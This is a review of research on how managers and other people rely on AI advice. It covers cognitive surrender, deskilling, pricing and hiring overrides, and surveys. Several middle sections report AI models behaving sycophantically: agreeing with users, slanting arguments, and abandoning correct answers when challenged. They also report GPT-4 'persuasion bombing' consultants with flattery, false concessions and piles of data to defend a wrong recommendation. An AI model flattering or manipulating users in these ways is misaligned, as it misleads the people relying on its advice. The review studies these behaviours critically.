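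Using the assistant was also optional, whereas Skitka's students and Beck's participants saw automated advice whether they wanted it or not. Shaw argues in Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that researchers need to let people decide whether to consult a live AI and what to ask it. This is closer to how a manager uses ChatGPT, and it lets researchers measure how often people seek advice as well as how often they take it.

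It is less clear why people skip the check. Shaw and Nave point to the assistant's fluent and confident style, but they never varied it, so they cannot say how much it mattered. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of human-like AI, notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause surrender. "Cognitive surrender" is a convenient name for accepting an answer unexamined, but there is only weak evidence that it is a separate mental process or that AI amounts to a third system of thought.

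### When deferring pays on average

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is better than the person. Their figures make it possible to calculate how good the AI has to be. If the assistant is right a share p of the time, and people consult and follow it as they did in Study 1, their expected accuracy in per cent is

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

Access to the assistant breaks even when this equals the unaided 45.8%, which gives

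p = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 = 0.362

Access to the AI therefore raises average accuracy when the AI is right more than about 36% of the time. (The paper's rounded figures, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15, would give 37.5%.) The threshold is low partly because many people make the same errors without the AI. If an AI failed on questions people usually get right, each error would do more harm, and the AI would have to be right more often for access to help.

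If the AI were right on 90 of 100 puzzles, people using it would solve about 67, compared with 46 alone. But on the ten puzzles the AI got wrong, they would solve about three, compared with between four and five alone. Someone who copied every answer would get the highest score, 90, but would catch none of the AI's errors.

This is a problem for a company that relies on employees to catch an AI's mistakes. Because the AI seldom fails, each employee may be right to defer to it, but then the company has almost no check on it. Participants in the experiments likewise had no reason to expect ChatGPT to be wrong half the time, so many of them behaved reasonably by Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard.

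The threshold also depends on how well people do alone. The same calculation for Study 3 gives the following results.

| Group | Solved without AI | Solved when AI was right | Solved when AI was wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

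The Study 3 thresholds are imprecise because each participant solved only one puzzle without AI. Their direction makes sense, though, since an adviser has to be better to help people who are already good at the task. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. Accepting AI advice readily can help even someone who is poor at telling right advice from wrong if the AI is more accurate than they are, but it becomes a disadvantage if they are more accurate than the AI.

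Two assumptions limit how well the calculation applies to strategy. The first is that people's reliance stays the same as the AI improves. If they consult a better AI more often and check it less, they will gain more from its right answers but also lose more from its wrong ones. The second is that every question matters equally. If the questions the AI gets wrong matter five times as much as the others, the Study 1 threshold rises from 36% to 74%. That could easily happen in business, where a model may be reliable on routine questions but not on the unusual decisions that determine whether a company survives.

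A person can also give an AI's judgement a lot of weight without surrendering to it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that people should weigh an AI's judgement as part of their total evidence rather than let it replace their other reasons. The helmet manager, for example, may know that her only Portuguese-speaking salesman is about to retire. However accurate the model is in general, it can't take this into account unless she tells it.

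### Whether judgement decays

Each experiment lasted a single session, but Shaw and Nave worry about what happens over years. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw describes one way over-reliance could grow. People first give AI structured tasks such as coding, see that it does them well, and then trust it in areas where it is less reliable. For example, a manager might rely on a model's strategic advice because it is good at summarising her sales reports. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

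A team led by the University of Bath applied this concern to managers in *A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). "Phronesis" is the practical wisdom people gain from experience. The team argues that managers under intense time pressure will use AI as a shortcut, ask fewer questions and learn less from their work, which it calls epistemic de-skilling. Managers who must justify their decisions may instead use AI to challenge their own reasoning and improve their judgement. The model is conceptual and includes no measurements of managers, so its claims are hypotheses, not evidence that managers are losing skill.

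The measured evidence comes from other kinds of work. Shaw and Nave cite an observational study of colonoscopy at several medical centres by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) as evidence that doctors can become worse at unaided diagnosis after using AI. This study is closer to the managers' case than any puzzle is, because experienced doctors were doing real work. But it had no random assignment, so something else that changed over the same period could explain part of the decline. Turner (2026) reports in *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability* that MIT researchers found people who had written with a model did worse once they lost access to it. They could have done worse because they had thought less about that particular task, without any lasting loss of ability.

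Deskilling also differs from the inherited bias that Vicente and Matute found, in which participants learned a specific error from the AI and went on making it. A manager could become worse at judging markets through lack of practice, even if every answer the AI gave her was correct.

Some losses of skill do little harm. Nave points out in the conference call that most people no longer wash clothes by hand or find their way without navigation software. Losing strategic judgement would do more harm, because somebody has to notice when the model is wrong. The loss would also be hard to see. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) warns that people and AI may do better together while the people become less able to do the task alone.

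If unaided accuracy in Study 1 fell from 45.8% to 40% and the other figures stayed the same, the break-even threshold would drop from 36% to about 22%. A company that compared its staff's performance with and without AI would conclude that the AI had become more valuable, when its staff had become less accurate without it.

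## When the model agrees with its user or argues back

In the puzzle experiments, Shaw and Nave fixed the assistant's wrong answers in advance, but in ordinary use a model's answer depends partly on what the user has written. If the helmet manager mentions that she wants to expand, the model may echo her view. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. If she doubts a recommendation and asks the model to justify it, the model may produce more and more arguments for it, even if it is wrong. Either response can make her more confident than she should be.

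### How training on approval can produce agreement

Developers train models partly on human approval. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well on that prediction. If people like answers that agree with them, this training rewards agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that training for immediate user satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. Naveed and Fain (2026) cite earlier evidence in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* that people can favour agreeable answers even when these are no more truthful.

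A slight preference can be enough. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 55 times out of 100 when two answers are otherwise equally good. The usual scoring formula turns this into an advantage of ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Training then multiplies the odds that the model agrees by

e^(0.20/β)

where β sets how strongly the developer penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training also rewards accuracy. But the result resembles the face experiment, in which a network exaggerated a slight human bias.

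### One acquisition, three questions

Suppose the manager's company could buy a Brazilian helmet maker, and the model has ten relevant facts. Five favour the purchase: a local factory that avoids import duty, contracts with two retail chains, a well-known brand, a good design team and a low price. Five count against it: heavy debt, old machines, a founder about to retire, a lawsuit, and helmets that may fail Brazil's new safety standard. The model's reply has room for eight of the ten facts. The following table is an illustration, not data from a study.

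| Question | Arguments for | Arguments against | Facts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should we buy this company?" | 4 | 4 | Design team, lawsuit |
| "I think we should buy this company. Do you agree?" | 5 | 3 | Debt, safety standard |
| "I'm against buying this company. Do you agree?" | 3 | 5 | Factory, retail contracts |

Every sentence in the three replies could be true. But if each argument doubled or halved the odds that the purchase was a good idea, someone who started at 50% would end at 80% after reading the supporter's reply and at 20% after reading the opponent's. The manager and a sceptical board member could each arrive at the meeting with an AI analysis that supported their own view.

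The five-to-three split is realistic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that 62% of the arguments OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 raised in conversation supported the user's initial leaning.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe sycophancy as a bias in which information people see. Checking each fact can expose hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods, but it will not reveal this bias. Sycophancy also adds to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe.

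They tested the idea with a game where people try to find a hidden rule behind sets of numbers. Among 105 people who played with an unmodified GPT model, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and varied widely from person to person. Other participants saw random examples of the true rule, which forced them to deal with numbers that contradicted their guesses.

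### Effects on certainty and trust

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, some with a version told to validate their views and some with one told to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini and separated the effect of one-sided facts from that of validation.

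The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones made them less extreme and less certain. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the disagreeable ones were highly biased. One-sided facts explained most of the change in attitudes, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. However, the researchers had instructed these chatbots to agree or disagree, and Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models had no effect on political attitudes.

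Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts. They first gave 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable actions to 11 models, including GPT-4o and others that are now old. Some prompts resembled office situations, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is easy to misread because it appears to be an average of the percentage-point gaps for the three sets of prompts, which were 48, 51 and 47. In the set with the 51-point gap, the human rate was zero by design, because the researchers had picked Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

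They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read one AI reply, which either affirmed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat. The table shows how much the affirming version changed people's ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical one.

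| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the affirming AI more. In the live chat, their trust was about 8% to 9% higher, and they were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. A warmer tone did not change the effect on their judgement, and neither did labelling the adviser as human, although people rated a supposedly human adviser more highly than an AI.

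The experiments had no neutral group, so they don't show whether the agreeable AI left people more self-righteous than they would have been with no advice. They show only that agreement and criticism lead people to different conclusions.

### Sycophantic advice that narrows disagreement

Conlon and Schwardmann did compare decisions made with and without AI. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much stock to produce when demand is uncertain, how to divide money between savings and an investment fund, and what a company will earn. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone and others after talking for about three minutes with a model set up to resemble ordinary ChatGPT or with a more sycophantic version.

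Without AI, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary model was measurably sycophantic, yet it narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected the ordinary model to widen the gap. In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the arguments supported the user, and the gap was about the same as without AI.

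The gap may have narrowed partly because even a slanted reply contains arguments the user had not considered. Users may also allow for the slant. A manager who has learned that the model usually gives her five arguments for her view and three against can treat that split as neutral and take notice only when the split is seven to one. Conlon and Schwardmann propose a mathematical model along these lines. It fits their finding that AI narrowed the gap more among people who used such tools at least weekly, although frequent users may differ from other people in other ways.

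The results are compatible with those of Rathje and Cheng, who found harm by testing chatbots told to agree or by comparing agreement with criticism. They are less reassuring about boardroom decisions, because participants had formed their leanings only minutes earlier, on problems that were new to them. A manager who has promoted an acquisition for a year already knows the main arguments against it, and she would lose some standing with her colleagues if she changed her mind. Three opposing arguments from a model would probably sway her less.

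### Whether a model that disagrees helps or only annoys

Current models are still sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments overall, although about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary version in the experiment. They found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024, and letting three of the models reason for longer made little difference. They counted replies with no recognisable arguments, 27% of the total, as evenly balanced, so the remaining replies were more slanted than the averages.

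Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with no special instructions, with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and with instructions to agree even if that made its answers less accurate.

| Test | Told to be objective | Default | Told to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user's view on disputed questions in language research (50% is neutral) | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
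| Told both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |
| Gave the right answer after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Gave the right answer to neutral knowledge questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% |

The instructions barely changed the model's general knowledge but strongly affected whether it stuck to a correct answer. A manager who argues with the default version may therefore talk it out of good advice.

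Users liked the objective version less than the default. In one study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on average, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. They also found it less respectful, although it had been instructed to be respectful. People changed their opinions about equally often with every version, but their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the default. Because the policies had no right answer, nobody can say whether the lower confidence was an improvement.

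In the other study, 198 people used the model for feedback on two emails, one about a wrong pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbours. The emails improved slightly after feedback from every version, by an average of 0.3 points on a 0-to-5 scale. Their final quality did not differ detectably between versions, so disagreement brought no measurable benefit, though such simple emails leave little room for one. The lower ratings in the policy discussions may be due to bluntness, since the instructions changed the model's manner as well as its willingness to disagree.

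The facts a model adds probably matter more than whether it sounds critical. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people moved further from their initial leaning when the model raised a larger share of opposing arguments, while flattery was the weakest predictor of their choices. This is only a correlation, but it fits the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which one-sided facts changed attitudes and validation mainly made the conversation pleasant. A model could stay friendly and still mention the Brazilian company's debt. Users also don't seem to want unlimited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful than the ordinary one.

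### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

A model can also persuade people of a wrong answer they did not already hold. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known business example, an experiment that the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran with university researchers in 2023. The 758 participants were junior BCG consultants, and their performance counted towards their annual bonuses. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two tasks, and to work either without AI or with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

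In the creative task, consultants invented a new shoe and planned its launch. Those with GPT-4 scored 40% higher than those without it, though their ideas were 41% less diverse. Consultants whose work departed further from GPT-4's draft tended to score lower.

For the business problem, consultants read interviews with executives of a fictitious clothing company, studied a spreadsheet and recommended one of its three brands for investment. Without AI, 85% chose the right brand. Those with GPT-4 did 23% worse, so about 65% were right if the figure is a relative fall. Many told the researchers they found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing. Even the consultants who had done best on an earlier unaided task did 17% worse with GPT-4.

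The researchers had designed this problem so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. The 23% therefore measures how consultants coped with a wrong answer, not how often AI harms consulting work. GPT-4 is also long out of date. *Organization Science* published the full study only in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

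A 30-minute training session made the harm worse, even though it included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a warning against relying on it heavily for such problems. Consultants who received the training did considerably worse on the business problem than those who used GPT-4 without it. McGlauflin (2023), writing in *Fortune*, attributed this to overconfidence, but Candelon and colleagues raised that only as a possibility. The session also taught consultants to write better prompts, which may have drawn more persuasive wrong answers out of GPT-4. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

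### What GPT-4 did when consultants challenged it

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues later studied how GPT-4 responded when consultants working on the clothing problem questioned its recommendation. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, they studied 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. When consultants asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 usually added statistics and analysis to support its original choice. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

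Some of these replies sounded like concessions. GPT-4 would tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" or apologise for a mistake, and then present the mistake as minor. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 produced large amounts of unrequested data, which could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgement.

Accounts of the sample size differ. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives it as 244 consultants. The 244 may include everyone who used GPT-4 on the problem, and the 72 only those who challenged it. That would also make the number of prompts more plausible, with an average of about 18 per person instead of 60.

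The study usefully describes GPT-4's replies, but it is weaker evidence that those replies changed consultants' minds. The researchers did not randomly assign consultants to challenge the model or to face a less persuasive one. Consultants who pushed harder also had longer conversations, which gave GPT-4 more opportunities to use every kind of appeal. GPT-4's recommendation on this problem was also wrong, so any defence of it looks like manipulation. On a problem where GPT-4 was right, the same persistence might have stopped a consultant from making a mistake.

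GPT-4 held to its recommendations, whereas GPT-5.4-mini gave up correct answers in the tests. The difference may come from the models or from how they were challenged. In the tests, a simulated user kept arguing for a particular wrong answer, which the model could accept. Many of the consultants asked GPT-4 to explain or justify its choice, and it could do that by adding arguments for what it had already recommended. A model's response to the manager's doubts is therefore weak evidence of whether its advice is good. The model may defend a bad acquisition when she asks for its reasons, and drop a sound objection when she says she disagrees.

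## Do managers trust AI advice too much or too little?

The consultants whom GPT-4 misled were junior staff, and most participants in the other experiments did not run companies. Senior managers might be harder to mislead because they have more experience, or easier because fewer people check their work. In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior executives a short description of an imagined investment in research and development and compared the effects of AI-based advice with those of human advice.

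AI advice had a more favourable effect on the executives' choices than human advice did, and they rated the quality of the resulting decision more highly. Keding and Meissner suggest that the executives trusted the AI more than a human adviser and believed that a decision made with AI had followed a more structured process. Someone who must wait years for a result can sensibly judge a decision by how carefully people made it. But the mention of AI may make a process look careful when nobody has compared the alternatives or checked the data.

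Keding and Meissner call their result over-reliance, but the investment was imaginary and had no outcome, so nobody can say whether the advice was wrong. The experiment shows algorithm appreciation, meaning that the executives responded better to advice because it came from an AI. People tend to give human advice too little weight, so executives who gave AI advice more weight might have come closer to the right amount. The higher ratings of decision quality are more worrying, because the executives had no results to justify them.

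An experiment with real stakes can test over-reliance more directly. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) paid participants according to their decisions and found that people followed AI advice under uncertainty even when it contradicted the available information or their own judgement. This often cost them money and harmed third parties. The researchers deliberately chose a task not tied to any profession, so the results do not show whether executives would do the same.

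Executives also differ in how they respond to AI advice. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* describes a study of 140 senior US executives, whose responses to AI recommendations depended on how they usually made decisions. Some reason in a structured way, some decide on impulse, some rely on other people and some put decisions off. An average response across executives may therefore describe few of them.

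### What makes people avoid or prefer algorithms

Earlier research had given Keding and Meissner reason to expect the opposite result. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people are less tolerant of an algorithm's errors than of a person's, which helps explain why they abandon an algorithm after seeing it fail. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people resisted algorithms when a task seemed subjective, the stakes were high or the system threatened their authority. Doctors, judges and supply-chain workers often discount AI advice. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reviews research finding that uncertainty increases aversion to algorithms, while letting people make small changes to an algorithm's output reduces it.

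Logg and colleagues (2019), among others, found algorithm appreciation, the tendency to rely more on advice from an algorithm than from a person. People are more likely to value an algorithm when they see the task as objective, such as predicting a number.

Most of these conditions suggest that managers would be averse to AI advice on strategy, which is uncertain, partly subjective and important to their own standing. The exception is visible error, which is rarer in strategy than in a task like pricing, where a manager sees every week whether a recommended price sold the stock. The executives in the vignette never saw the AI fail, which may be why they liked its advice, although nobody has tested that explanation directly.

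It would also mean that a manager's trust depends more on how easy an error is to notice than on how serious it is. She may start to doubt a model's entire market analysis because it misspells the name of a Brazilian retail chain, without noticing that it overestimates demand by half.

People can also override a good algorithm without disliking it. According to ESMT Berlin (2023), its researchers Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan argue that people may fail to learn how good a machine is unless they keep taking its advice into account. A manager who rejects every recommendation to enter a new market can do so for years without seeing any evidence that she is wrong.

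### Overrides in pricing and stocking

Shops make the same kind of decision thousands of times, so researchers can measure what happens when managers overrule an algorithm. The algorithms in these studies forecast demand or recommend prices from sales data. They are not language models, and the companies had much better evidence of how well the algorithms worked than anyone has for a chatbot's strategic advice.

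The fashion retailer Zara built a tool that recommended prices for its clearance sales. The tool raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot, but when Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven sales campaigns and concluded that managers were still following their old rule of thumb of watching how fast stock was running out, although their goal was to maximise revenue. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers were 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommendation for each additional week needed to clear the stock, and 6.8% more likely for each additional price they had to set. Franchise managers with more prices to set showed a weak tendency to do the opposite and leave the extra work to the tool.

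Zara then changed what managers saw on the screen. Displaying the revenue measure that the tool was maximising had no significant effect. After Zara added a reference point that made this number easier to interpret, franchise managers followed the tool 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%. Better information reduced their under-reliance, though they still rejected many recommendations. The study examines why managers deviated and does not estimate the cost of each override, but the pilot suggests that overrides were reducing Zara's revenue.

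Managers can sometimes improve on a tool's advice by overriding it. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of car spare parts whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but the merchants did better than the tool for products whose sales were still growing and worse for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a new part has little sales history for a tool to use, while a merchant may already know which cars are becoming popular. A first entry into Brazil is more like the new part, which is some reason to give the helmet manager's own knowledge more weight.

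The largest experiments took place at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion in a narrow area such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace it with a deeper discount, but they always apply the same discount in every country.

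The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. The researchers took the half of these overrides that a company forecast ranked lowest for profit margin and blocked a random subset of them, without the category managers' knowledge. The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered 650,000 products in eight countries, and the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. The table shows the effect of blocking on products for which managers had set their own discount.

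| Effect of blocking overrides | Lowest-ranked half | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Number sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% looks so large partly because these products earned little in total, with profits in one part of the group offset by losses in the other. Still, the lowest-ranked overrides clearly did harm. In the second experiment, the overrides ranked above the median increased profit, so blocking them cost the company money. Zalando would therefore do best to block only some overrides, and its own forecast was a fairly good guide to which ones.

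A category manager would have had trouble seeing this from sales alone, because the lowest-ranked overrides nearly tripled the number of items sold while reducing profit. She could have concluded that she had beaten the algorithm. An important limit is that the experiment lasted only two weeks, so it would miss the cost of any larger discounts needed later in the season for clothes that didn't sell at a higher price.

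Some managers ignore recommendations because they receive too many. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, from the University of Salzburg, summarises a hotel-pricing study in which Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner found that managers struggled to adjust room prices because the software recommended so many changes. Counting ignored recommendations as rejections could overstate distrust, because the managers may never have considered most of them.

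### Overruling a hiring test

Managers also overrule algorithms when hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs online. An algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red, and 445 hiring managers were free to disregard the rating. The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one.

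Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicant pools had similar scores. If they had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, their recruits should have been better. Turnover was expensive for these companies because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. Hoffman and colleagues also found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people, though they had hourly output data for only about a quarter of the workers. In an earlier draft, they estimated that the test itself had lengthened completed employment by about 15%, so its ratings were worth following.

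The evidence is weaker than Zalando's because the managers who could overrule the test were not chosen at random. The researchers also had no record of job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green applicant had declined an offer would appear to have ignored the test. Recruiters can also make the opposite mistake. In a study by Dell'Acqua (2022), cited by Yang and colleagues, recruiters screened applications less well because they trusted a high-performing AI too much.

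### Bankers with the final say

Yang and colleagues measured how experts used an AI's advice and how customers responded to the resulting recommendations. In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers at a large German savings bank assessed personal loans as possible investments for customers. Each banker judged ten loans alone, then saw a neural network's estimate of the risk of default and made a final recommendation. Bankers were paid for two recommendations drawn at random, one made before seeing the AI's estimate and one made after, and earned ten euros for each correct one.

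The bankers moved towards the AI but still disagreed with its recommendation on 30% of the loans. Their final recommendations were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's own, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures give a rough idea of how good their disagreements were. Each recommendation was either to invest or not to invest, so whenever the two differed, one of them was right. If the AI was right in x of 30 disagreements and the banker in the rest, then

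x − (30 − x) = 3, so x = 16.5

The bankers were therefore right in about 13.5 of every 30 disagreements, or 45%, so they corrected nearly as many mistakes as they introduced. Some of the disagreements may not have reflected distrust, because the bankers saw only the AI's risk estimate and had to decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable. With 27 bankers, the study could also have missed a moderate loss of accuracy.

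The bankers' involvement made a larger difference to the people who received the advice. The researchers recruited customers at two branches and analysed the choices of 130 of them. Customers decided whether to invest in each of ten loans, received advice, and decided again. The final choices of customers who believed the advice came from a banker working with an AI matched it 15.5 percentage points more often than those of customers who believed it came from an AI alone. The effect was concentrated in the riskier loans. A third group, told only about the banker, followed the advice about as often as the group told about both.

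Customers therefore did not seem to think that a banker and an AI were especially accurate together. A follow-up experiment with 100 people online pointed instead to emotional trust in the human adviser. This trust helped the customers because seven of the ten recommendations were right, but it would have hurt them if the advice had been bad. Similarly, the helmet company's board might be wary of a chatbot's plan for Brazil but approve it after a respected director presents it, even if she has changed almost nothing.

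### What managers say in surveys

Surveys suggest more trust in AI than the pricing studies do. In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers about AI. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports the shares who said they trusted AI more than their own judgement.

| Position | People surveyed | Trust AI over their own judgement |
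|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Employees who manage nobody | 2,952 | 16.3% |

Sampling error could explain the gap between executives and managers, since a random sample of 503 people has a margin of error of about four points, but the gap between the first two groups and the third is too large for that. The survey included only people who already used AI at work, so it left out executives who avoid it, perhaps because they distrust it.

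Peck points out that the survey did not measure whether executives follow AI advice on important decisions. Executives who prefer AI to their own judgement also don't necessarily trust it too much, since AI is better on some questions. To find over-reliance, researchers have to record what managers do with the advice and compare it with the result, as in an experiment where executives forecast Nvidia's share price with ChatGPT.

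Other answers in the survey show that trust and use are only loosely connected. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that 81% of executives said they always or usually check the facts in AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Brian Elliott, who helped lead the research, thinks this is because they are less likely to lose their jobs over a mistake. An executive who uses an answer she doubts may be over-relying on AI without trusting it, much as Skitka's students followed an aid they underrated.

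Elliott also suggests that AI suits leaders because they mostly need summaries and general answers, while their staff work on details, where its errors are easier to see. If he is right, leaders trust AI more than their staff do partly because their work is different. That would also fit the research on aversion, since leaders would see fewer of the errors that put people off.

An estimate for Europe has an even weaker connection to behaviour. Radu (2026), in *AI Decision Bias Risk Among European Managers*, concludes that 30.9% of European managers, or about three million people, are at high risk of bias from AI. She used answers from 7,637 managers and supervisors in 28 countries to the European Social Survey of 2022–2023. To count as high-risk, a manager had to meet three conditions:

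- using the internet for at least four hours on a typical day
- rating her freedom to organise her own work at 7 or more out of 10
- rating her influence over her organisation's policy at 7 or more out of 10

None of these conditions involves AI. A manager who spends the evening watching films online could qualify. A manager who uses the internet for three hours could not, even if they ask a chatbot about every major decision. Radu acknowledges that the survey did not measure AI use at work and that her index measures conditions for bias, not bias itself. The survey also dates from around the launch of ChatGPT, when few managers can have been consulting it regularly.

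Her finding that internet use is by far the strongest predictor of risk is close to circular, because heavy internet use is part of her definition of risk. She gets the three million by multiplying the 30.9% by the number of managers in the European Union and by 91%, a figure for the share of European organisations that use AI. This assumes that the managers in her index are as likely as any others to work in those organisations, and doesn't account for whether they use AI themselves. The 30.9% is best read as the share of managers who are online a lot and have considerable authority, and it doesn't measure how many accept wrong advice.

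### Pressure to follow the machine

How much a manager trusts AI may matter less than how her superiors will react if she ignores it. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment in which some participants received an AI recommendation and chose whether to follow it, while others, acting as their managers, set their bonuses. ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice* explains that the managers saw all, one or none of the AI's recommendations. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) reports that managers paid smaller bonuses to people who had departed from the AI's advice, even when their own judgement had led to a better decision.

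Managers were especially likely to penalize employees for overriding AI advice when the decision turned out badly, according to Adi Gaskell's blog post *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*. The post also describes deferring to AI as a way to avoid blame. Employees who follow bad advice can point to the system, while those who overrule the system have to explain their decision.

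An example with invented amounts shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the helmet company's analyst must either accept a model's sales forecast or replace it with her own, and exactly one of the two forecasts will prove right. Her boss pays the following bonuses, in thousands of kroner.

| | She proves right | She proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the AI | 10 | 5 |
| She overrides the AI | 8 | 0 |

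If the analyst is 60% sure that her own forecast is right, the company would want her to use it. But overriding the AI would earn her an average of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, while following it would earn her 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. Overriding would earn her more only if she were more than 77% sure of her own forecast. Between 50% and 77%, she earns more by submitting the AI's forecast, even though she thinks her own is more likely to be right.

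If a manager notices an error in the model's advice but agrees with the model anyway, training her to notice errors would not help. The company would also mistake her agreement for trust when it reviewed its records.

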